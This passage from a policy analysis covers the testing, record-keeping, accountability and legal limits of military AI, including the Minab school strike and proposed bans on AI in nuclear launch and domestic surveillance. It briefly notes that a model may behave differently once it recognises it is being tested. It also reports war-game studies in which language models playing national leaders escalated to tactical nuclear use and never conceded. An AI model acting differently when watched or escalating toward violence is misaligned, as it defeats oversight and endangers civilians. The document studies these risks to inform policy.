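If the drone's software were updated weekly, 156 versions would enter service during one three-year verification. Wood and Hamilton note that models benefit from retraining on fresh data from the war zone, and that Ukraine has adapted its systems within days. But testing a version can take longer than building the next one, and small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in significant, hard-to-trace ways.

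The rule on similar variants doesn't solve this. Suppose each weekly update changes how the drone classifies a random 1% of vehicles. Every version would look almost identical to the one before, but after a year the software would have reclassified about 41% of vehicles at least once (1 − 0.99^52), and after three years about 79%. The bill seems to require a comparison with the version that officials verified, which would limit this drift. It doesn't specify who makes the comparison, or how different a version has to be before it needs its own review. The directive is clearer because it lists what matters: the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected countermeasures.

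The main safeguard would therefore have to be re-testing, where the bill largely copies the directive. Both require "appropriate" testing after any change, using automated tools where feasible, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Both also require extra tests for new "operating states". Searching, tracking and attacking might be three such states for the drone, and a change in how it moves between them could require testing the whole system again. This approach suits conventional software better than a trained model. Retraining could leave every state unchanged and still make the drone mistake milk lorries for rocket trucks. The general duty to test would still apply, but someone would have to decide that the update needed more than a routine check.

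Tests also show less when a model can recognise that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in the field.

Wood and Hamilton propose continuous review, in which militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that engineers hear about a problem before building more versions on top of it. This is better than first reviewing a finished product, because it would probably catch some faults early. But companies could choose not to ask for advice, including those that need it most. An adviser who helped shape a design might also be reluctant to criticise it later, so the officials who approve the weapon should be different people.

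The bill's fixed periods suit hardware, and they could suit software too if reviewers decided in advance what an update may change. Engineers could run every new version of the drone's software through thousands of recorded and simulated scenes overnight, including some that the developers had never seen. A version that did worse at recognising buses wouldn't be released, even if it found more rocket trucks. Adding a new type of target, moving to a different region or removing a human approval step would need a full review. Units could keep the previous version ready to reinstall. Simulated scenes include only what their authors thought of, so testers would still need regular field trials.

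Blocking frequent updates altogether would be a mistake, because the ability to change software quickly is partly a safety feature. The directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### The order to revise the directive

In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review of it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that links the steps of an attack.

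The memorandum doesn't specify what the Pentagon should change in the review. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires national security agencies to test AI systems and make sure people can control them. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods to the White House. A revised directive could satisfy the memorandum by cutting the number of reviewers or giving the same reviewers better tests.

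Gallego worried that the deadline was too short to analyse the risks. Besides his question about friendly fire, he asked how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm. He also warned that if an autonomous weapon killed people in a host country, that country's government might restrict American bases or flights. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Careful testing therefore matters for military strength as well as for protecting civilians.

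Gallego had received no reply about a week after sending the letter, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, since it sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without a human operator.

The revision was still unpublished in early December, so there are no known changes to assess. The Pentagon may have finished it and kept it private, as it did with its targeting doctrine. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current on 23 September.

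### Faster fielding or slower review

The Pentagon's wider plans depend on speed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by October 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also issued guidance to reform the lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

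Safety is a serious reason to speed up review. If the enemy finds a way to make ambulances look like rocket trucks to a drone's sensors, the faulty version stays in use while the correction is reviewed. Delay can also get soldiers killed when an older weapon no longer works against new jamming. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that policy on this technology can be outdated within six months and has to take account of what adversaries are doing.

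Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon and co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, told NOTUS he wasn't very worried about the update. He trusts the military to prioritise reliability. This is partly reassuring, because commanders don't want weapons that miss or hit their own troops. But they have a weaker incentive to find errors that harm foreign civilians, especially if those errors never come to light.

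One argument for slower review is that a faulty update can put the same mistake into a thousand drones overnight, while a tired analyst may approve one wrong target. Wood and Hamilton also warn that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. Removing such a rule saves time but risks a repeat of the accident.

Review doesn't always slow weapons development. When the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that it had turned a vague process into one people could follow, without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light". Developers may hesitate to start work on a weapon if they can't tell what would get it approved.

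The deputy secretary of defense can already waive the senior review in an emergency, so urgent cases don't require a weaker review for every weapon. The waiver mostly needs an end date. If it lapsed after 90 days, troops could have a weapon when they needed it, and its developers would have three months to produce the evidence reviewers normally see first.

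## Decision records, incident reports and investigations

Tests before fielding can't reproduce a war, so some evidence of how an AI system performs has to come from its use. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, considers checking the results more important than whether a human or a machine decides. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes him as saying that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis argues that without such checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

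### What a decision record has to contain

Suppose a targeting system recommends a strike on a rocket truck, an officer approves it, and the target turns out to have been a milk truck. By the time an investigator arrives a month later, the officer has approved several hundred other targets and barely remembers this one. A good record of the decision might look like this invented example.

| Item | Entry for this strike | What an investigator can learn |
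|---|---|---|
| Data | Drone video from 14:02; phone location from 13:10; vehicle record last updated in 2023 | Whether the information was already wrong or out of date |
| Model version and settings | Version 41; lists anything that scores above 0.80 | Whether engineers can reproduce the mistake, and what else this version proposed |
| Recommendation and confidence | Rocket truck, 0.91, third on a list of 40; alert that the vehicle record is old | Whether the software misjudged the lorry, and whether it issued a warning |
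| What the officer saw | One still image and the score; the alert was on a second tab, which the officer didn't open | Whether the officer could have noticed the mistake |
| Time taken | Opened at 14:05:10, approved at 14:05:31 | Whether there was time for a real check |
| Decision and reason | Approved: "shape and phone match" | What the officer relied on |

The officer took 21 seconds and relied on a phone location that was 55 minutes old. Moving the alert to the first screen and allowing more time would probably do more good than punishing the officer. Without the entry recording what the officer saw, the investigator would find only that the system had issued an alert, and might conclude that the officer had ignored it.

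Engineers need to archive old versions of the model, because a system with weekly updates will be several versions ahead by the time anyone investigates. They also need to save each output, since a large language model can give different answers to the same question. The Senate's draft NDAA calls for records of the data and logic behind target selection. A model's written explanation is weak evidence of that logic, because it may not reflect how the model arrived at its output.

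Records should also cover the recommendations that officers rejected. Otherwise nobody can calculate a rejection rate, which is one of the figures missing for both Maven and Lavender. Four hundred approvals made in 21 seconds each suggest that commanders set the pace, whereas a single one may be a lapse.

Software can save nearly all of this automatically. At 5 megabytes per target, enough for a screenshot and the key data, records for the 13,000 targets US forces struck in the first month in Iran would take up 65 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Drone video needs far more space, but the record can point to an archived copy. The officer has to spend time only on the reason, which is also the least reliable entry, because people who expect a lawyer to read it will write something safe. Someone outside the unit that carried out the strike should keep a copy of the whole record, so that the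 unit can't alter it.

### Reporting failures and near misses

Other units can learn from the record of one strike only if someone compares it with records of other strikes. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate's draft NDAA would create an incident repository for this purpose, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Aviation already has something similar. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew. The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in confidential reports of mistakes, and NASA removes the names and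 publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations reported within ten days. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

For a decision-support system, a near miss is a wrong recommendation that a reviewer catches. If 100 of a day's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half, the repository could receive 50 reports of cases where nobody was hurt, which staff would find fairly easy to discuss. The other 50 would be wrongful strikes. These may never come to light because, unlike a plane crash, the bombing of a wrong house abroad can escape the military's notice. A military repository therefore also needs reports from outsiders, such as residents and aid groups.

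Pilots trust NASA with reports of their mistakes partly because it can't punish them. To get equally honest reports from targeting staff, Congress would have to give the repository to an office that neither buys AI nor disciplines its users, and protect people who report their own mistakes. It should also avoid ranking units by the number of reports, since a unit that reports more may simply be more honest.

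The definition of an incident also affects which cases are recorded. If a system proposes a school as a target because a database lists the building as a naval base, the software has worked as designed. An office that collects only reports of malfunctions might leave that case out.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Something like this may have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

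The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses, according to Just Security. It was once part of the base, but maps have marked it as a school since at least 2013, ProPublica reported. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible. The investigative group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible.

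Most press accounts agree that the military relied on old intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. As with the TWA crash, someone had noticed the danger, but the people who needed the warning never received it.

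Commanders may also have had a more recent warning. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior officers bypassed alerts about severely outdated intelligence on Iranian targets. Two of his sources said they did so for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.

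Accounts conflict over AI's role in the Iran school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the analysts who compile target lists years ahead. They argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because even an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg's later investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, found that Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much.

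These accounts are partly compatible, since analysts could have left a wrong entry on an old list and Maven could have turned it into a recommendation. It is unclear whether Maven only passed the mistake on or also made people less likely to catch it. Bloomberg's account deserves somewhat more weight because it came later and from people closer to the inquiry, but its sources are anonymous. If staff trusted the software's recommendation while dismissing alerts about the underlying intelligence, haste probably mattered at least as much as automation bias.

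Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), but that is not very reassuring while the Pentagon withholds most of the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. Descriptions of Claude's general use differ. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Neither description shows that anyone used Claude on the Minab site.

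### The unpublished investigation

The American military assesses the damage from a strike in up to three phases. According to Cohen, analysts completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July. An American official told CNN that a formal investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

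Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Central Command then let only a handful of officers see the interview findings. Cohen's sources thought the findings could have helped commanders still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. NASA, by contrast, widely shares what it learns from pilots' reports.

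A general from outside Central Command gave the command the findings in April. The American official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more study. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon still hadn't released the findings by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. By comparison, the military took under seven months to publish a redacted report on its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

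A few records would settle most of the dispute about AI:

- The dated history of the site's entry in the target database and in Maven would show whether a person or the software proposed it for the first day.
- The log of alerts would show who received a warning about this building, and who dismissed it.
- Vetting records would show whether anyone checked the intelligence behind the target. The Decoder reports that this step is optional and that it is unclear whether Central Command took it.
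- Screen captures and approval times would help to test the claim of overconfidence. Staff who opened only Maven's summary relied on the software, whereas staff who studied recent images and missed the school made the kind of mistake Albergotti describes.
- Any questions that staff put to Claude about the site, and its answers, would show whether it played a part.

Some of this would reveal intelligence sources, but a summary would not have to. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened".

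### Who is responsible

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but that person may not be the one most to blame.

A state is responsible for its forces' violations of the law of armed conflict, even if no individual committed a crime. The law requires feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the United States failed to take these precautions.

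The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, but convicting an individual is harder because someone who honestly mistakes a school for a naval building normally lacks the required intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient intent in a case about attacks on civilians. Under that standard, an officer who dismissed an alert about this building would be much easier to convict than one who never saw it.

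Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply if the people involved made only honest mistakes. Military discipline has a lower threshold and can cover negligence. After the Kunduz attack, which killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges.

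Some philosophers argue that AI can leave nobody to blame, because programmers can't foresee everything a learning system will do, commanders can't control its choices, and punishing a machine is pointless. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

One reply is that someone chose to use a system they couldn't predict. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That officer would have a strong reason to reject an unreliable weapon. But it would still be unfair to punish someone who had taken all reasonable care.

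With decision-support systems, a person approves each strike, but that may not be enough to avoid the gap. If Sterz and colleagues are right, an officer who had no way of knowing about an error isn't morally responsible for it. Responsibility then lies largely with whoever left too little time for checks or removed the people who did them. Many people may each have contributed a little, and good records make it possible to trace what each did.

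The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the nearest operator will take too much of the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, operators protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

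Her cases show that this can happen but not how often, and operators are sometimes at fault. People can also blame software for failures that humans caused. If the public concludes that AI bombed the school, it may overlook the commanders who bypassed warnings.

Safety investigators in aviation and medicine use the substitution test to separate these cases. They ask whether a competent colleague in the same position would have made the same mistake. With a full decision record, an investigator could show ten other officers the saved screen for the milk lorry and give each 21 seconds to decide. The fault lies mainly with the screen or the time limit if nine approve the strike, while the original officer's decision needs more explanation if nine refuse.

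### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

From 2022 the Pentagon built up a staff of about 200 to reduce civilian harm and learn from it, ProPublica reports. Their job was to map where civilians lived before a campaign and update the list of sites that forces may not strike, then afterwards to assess reports of deaths and use the lessons in training. Critics feared that the extra oversight would make commanders hesitate. Former staff say that about 90% of this work has ended under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran war.

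Civilian-harm specialists didn't assess the Minab site before the strike, according to Bloomberg, which linked their absence partly to the cuts. They might have missed the school even if they had assessed the site, but their job included looking for schools next to military bases.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The center had also developed a layer of civilian information for Maven's maps. In an Army exercise, the center's AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97%. This suggests that AI could speed up the checks as well as the targeting, though the figure doesn't measure accuracy.

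The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully met any of its 11 civilian-harm objectives by the end of September 2025 (Department of War OIG, 2026). Slow hiring and weak direction had caused delays before the cuts began. The Army also stopped funding a shared database of civilian-harm reports that was due in October 2025, five months before Minab. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

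The under secretary for policy rejected a recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the Pentagon remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal requirements. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers wrote in a July letter, quoted in The Intercept (2026), that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to "comply with the law".

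The inspector general's work on AI is mostly secret. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* examined how the agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had adopted Maven. The report is classified, and so is its only recommendation, which remains open. In June 2026 the office began following up on its earlier advice on AI, according to the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). An unclassified summary could at least disclose whether the Pentagon keeps full records of the recommendations Maven produces, without identifying any targets.

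## Prohibited uses, with nuclear launch as the main case

Some legislators propose banning AI from the nuclear launch decision altogether. They want a rule that doesn't depend on people supervising software well, because a military might have no chance to apply the lessons of a mistaken launch, whereas investigating a mistaken air strike can help it avoid another.

### Bans and standards

The Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard, so someone has to check whether each weapon, and each way of using it, complies. With a ban, such as a law forbidding AI to launch nuclear weapons, officials don't have to assess how accurate the software is, and a supplier can't win an exception by improving it.

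The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so a precise rule is worthwhile mainly for conduct that happens often. Nuclear launch seems to warrant a precise rule even though it is extremely rare, because a vague standard acquires its meaning as officials and courts apply it to successive cases, and waiting for a series of nuclear cases to clarify it would be unacceptable.

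The difficulty with a ban is deciding what it should cover. A ban that is too wide outlaws useful software, such as a program that helps a radar operator tell a missile from a satellite, while one that is too narrow lets people continue the dangerous use by describing it differently.

Some bans work as standards. The Senate's draft NDAA would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A reviewer would still have to apply that undefined phrase to decide whether a weapon breaks the prohibition, so the draft is weaker than the ban described in the headline.

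U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), comes much closer to banning autonomous weapons. It would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use them, with a short list of exceptions. One exception resembles the Pentagon's existing one for operator-supervised defences of bases and crewed ships, and covers only a defined area and period. An official could check most of its terms against a weapon's design documents. Excepted weapons would also have to allow appropriate human judgment, in addition to meeting the terms of their exception.

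### Where the line can fall in nuclear command

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Suppose a satellite detects heat that could come from missiles leaving Russia. Software and analysts work out whether it is a launch and how many missiles there are. Officers brief the president, who chooses from prepared options with targets that planners selected long before. Officers then send a coded order, and crews launch. A land-based missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and the other steps use up much of that time, so the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

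Nuclear launch decisions are the easiest use of AI to prohibit, because few people want software to make them. In 2019, however, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster missiles might leave the president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system that could respond in time. Their worry is reasonable, but an automated response would turn a false warning into a war with nobody able to stop it. Hardening communications and putting more weapons on submarines, which can wait out an attack, would address the same worry with less risk.

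Target selection is harder to define. Planners have used computers to match warheads with targets for decades, and US law defines AI broadly enough that some of those older programs might count as AI. It is also unclear where selection starts. An AI model that finds a mobile missile launcher in satellite images hasn't formally selected it as a target, but planners can only target launchers that have been found.

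A complete ban on AI in nuclear warning systems would probably be a mistake, since a better model might recognise a false alarm that older software misses. But an unnoticed error does the most damage here, because the president would hear of an attack as a fact. AI advice to the president has the same problem and is harder to police, because a military can inspect a warning system but an aide can ask a commercial chatbot a question from a phone.

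### From policy to proposed law

The American rule began as policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. But an administration can drop its own policy at any time.

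In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to make the rule law, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill would have barred federal money for using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without meaningful human control. It defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use.

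In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had publicly agreed on this. Their statement doesn't mention warning or targeting, and it gives neither side a way to check on the other.

A month later Biden signed the 2025 NDAA, which declares that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These include checking messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The act put the idea into law as a statement of policy, which doesn't forbid anything in particular.

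The Senate committee's 2026 draft bars AI and autonomy from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted in Arms Control Today. The committee took the ban from the Coons-Reed bill and added "detonation". Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, reported in December that the House and Senate still had separate versions of the NDAA.

Gillibrand's bill bans AI from selecting nuclear targets and from the "execution" of a launch, but it does not cover the decision to launch. It is usually described as wider than the committee's draft because the draft does not ban AI from selecting nuclear targets. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill also bans AI from executing a launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

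| | Deciding to launch | Carrying out the launch | Selecting targets | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 policy | Human in the loop | Human in the loop | Human in the loop where critical | Human in the loop where critical |
| 2025 NDAA | No specific rule | Human action required, as policy | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Committee draft | Banned | Not named | Not named | Not named |
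| Slotkin | Not named | Banned | Not named | Not named |
| Gillibrand | Not named in the ban | Banned | Banned | Senior review, if the Pentagon designates the use |

These gaps matter less than they appear to in the table, because software that launched a weapon unprompted would both decide and execute, so a ban on either would cover it. They matter more when people and software split the tasks, as when a model recommends a launch that a person carries out, or a person decides and software sends the orders. A single clause could easily prohibit AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, executing it or selecting its targets.

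The Coons-Reed wording has two further weaknesses. First, it bars the use of AI "for the decision" to launch, a phrase that could cover all software that informs the decision, including every modern warning system, or only software that makes it. The Pentagon would surely choose the narrower reading, which would still let AI advise on a launch. Second, the ban binds the secretary of defense, but the decision belongs to the president, so the ban arguably wouldn't cover a White House aide who asked a chatbot whether to retaliate.

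Gillibrand's bill handles uses close to those it bans more carefully. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Pentagon would designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, which can include anything related to nuclear command, control and communications. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would then have to confirm in writing that testing, legal review, fallback procedures and logging were complete. The Pentagon would notify Congress 15 days before first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Banning a few acts and reviewing everything near them is a sensible combination. However, the drafting needs one correction, because the list of uses an official may approve begins with nuclear target selection and launch, which another section bans.

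### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Relations with Washington were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

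Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he didn't believe the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. He also said he was never certain and had put the odds at about even. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

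Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, though popular accounts sometimes describe him as the man who decided not to launch. He couldn't have launched anything or stopped his superiors from launching, so he had neither approval control nor veto control over a nuclear strike. But his job gave him influence over what the people with that control believed. How close the world came to war is uncertain. Russia told the United Nations in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have acted on one source alone. That may be true, but Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to wait for another.

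A ban on AI in the launch decision would have changed nothing that night, because people were already responsible for that decision. Petrov's role was at the warning step. Unlike the committee's draft, the 2022 policy protects a role like his, because it requires a human for actions critical to informing the president.

His scepticism also made statistical sense because, as in the Patriot example, most alarms are false when real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of alarms are genuine. If a crisis makes an attack ten times as likely, that share rises to about 9%. A high confidence score shows only that a flash looks like a missile, so someone still has to consider how likely an attack is.

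Better software might have recognised the sunlight and not raised the alarm. That is a fair argument for using AI in warning systems, provided that an independent sensor must confirm an attack and officers see each sensor's report separately. A model that merges satellite and radar data into a single answer hides any disagreement between them, which a person in Petrov's position needs to see.

### Language models in simulated crises

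No public evidence shows how a language model would influence a president, but researchers have had models play the role of national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total, choosing each turn from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

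At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to make concessions or surrender. Threats more often provoked a stronger response than a retreat. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

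An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, also found escalation but far less nuclear use. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, eight countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. The team ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, but nuclear strikes were rare. The GPT-4 version without safety training was the most erratic.

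The difference between 95% and "rare" is probably due largely to differences between the games. Payne put two nuclear powers into an acute crisis and gave them a detailed range of nuclear options, while one of the earlier scenarios began with no conflict. To imitate accidents, his game also sometimes made an action more severe than the player had intended, and this happened in 86% of the conflicts. The 95% therefore describes how these models behaved in this game, not how often AI would start a nuclear war.

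Neither study had human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices. Experts also sometimes escalate in war games, so a model's high escalation rate doesn't by itself show that a president would be safer without the model.

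Playing a leader in these games differs from advising a real one. An adviser answers questions, other advisers can object, and the president knows that real cities are at stake. A model may treat the exercise as fiction, in which a crisis that ends quietly makes a poor story. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave more or less aggressively.

Still, the simulations give reason to doubt that a model shares the reluctance that has kept leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. The most relevant finding is GPT-5.2's change under a deadline, because a president facing a missile warning would also have one. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers a false warning, let some of them consult a model, and count how many recommend a launch. Such an experiment would be feasible, because the West Point and Israeli studies used similar designs for ordinary targets.

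### The ban on domestic monitoring

The Senate draft's other main prohibition would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people inside the United States, Bloomberg Law reported. The dispute over Anthropic's own restrictions had brought the subject to Congress's attention. The ban would cover the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, because both are part of the Pentagon, but it wouldn't affect the FBI or the police.

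AI greatly reduces the labour needed for such monitoring. Software can take minutes to work out from phone records who attended a protest, where each person lives and whom they met afterwards, a task that might once have taken analysts weeks. The need for that labour used to limit monitoring in practice, as it did targeting, and a law may now have to limit it instead.

The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate, the basis of the committee's version, begins by barring AI monitoring of anyone "reasonably believed to be in the United States" without a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. It also bars collecting or analysing information about them in ways the Constitution doesn't permit, "regardless of the origin of the data". The bill's exemptions for missile defences and for systems that aren't weapons don't remove this prohibition, so it covers intelligence software.

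The ban then makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Read literally, this makes the ban redundant, because it would forbid only warrantless monitoring that is already unlawful.

The exception does have a legitimate purpose. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court can approve a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent without probable cause of an ordinary crime. Without some exception, the Pentagon couldn't use AI to translate calls it had lawfully recorded. Courts also prefer not to read a clause as meaningless, so a judge might decide that an activity is "in accordance with" law only if a statute authorises it, not just if no statute forbids it.

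How the exception is read matters a great deal when an agency buys its data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought commercial phone-location data, some of it from Americans' phones, and didn't think it needed a warrant to search the data. It said its staff had searched the American data five times in two and a half years. An analyst might now ask a model to use such data to identify everyone at a protest. The agency could argue that this is allowed if the exception covers whatever no law forbids, but it probably isn't allowed if the exception requires a statute that authorises the search.

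Other proposals draw the boundary elsewhere:

- Slotkin's bill would require an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for monitoring and would never allow it solely because of protected speech or similar rights. The protest search would fail on both counts.
- Gillibrand's bill lists the banned acts, including matching identities across datasets, mapping someone's routine or contacts, assigning risk scores and keeping watchlists. It also bans buying data mainly to get around legal protections.
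- A proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would deny money for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. On bought data, this leaves the question to the courts. The defence secretary would also have to certify each year that the amendment's prohibitions still fit the current risk.

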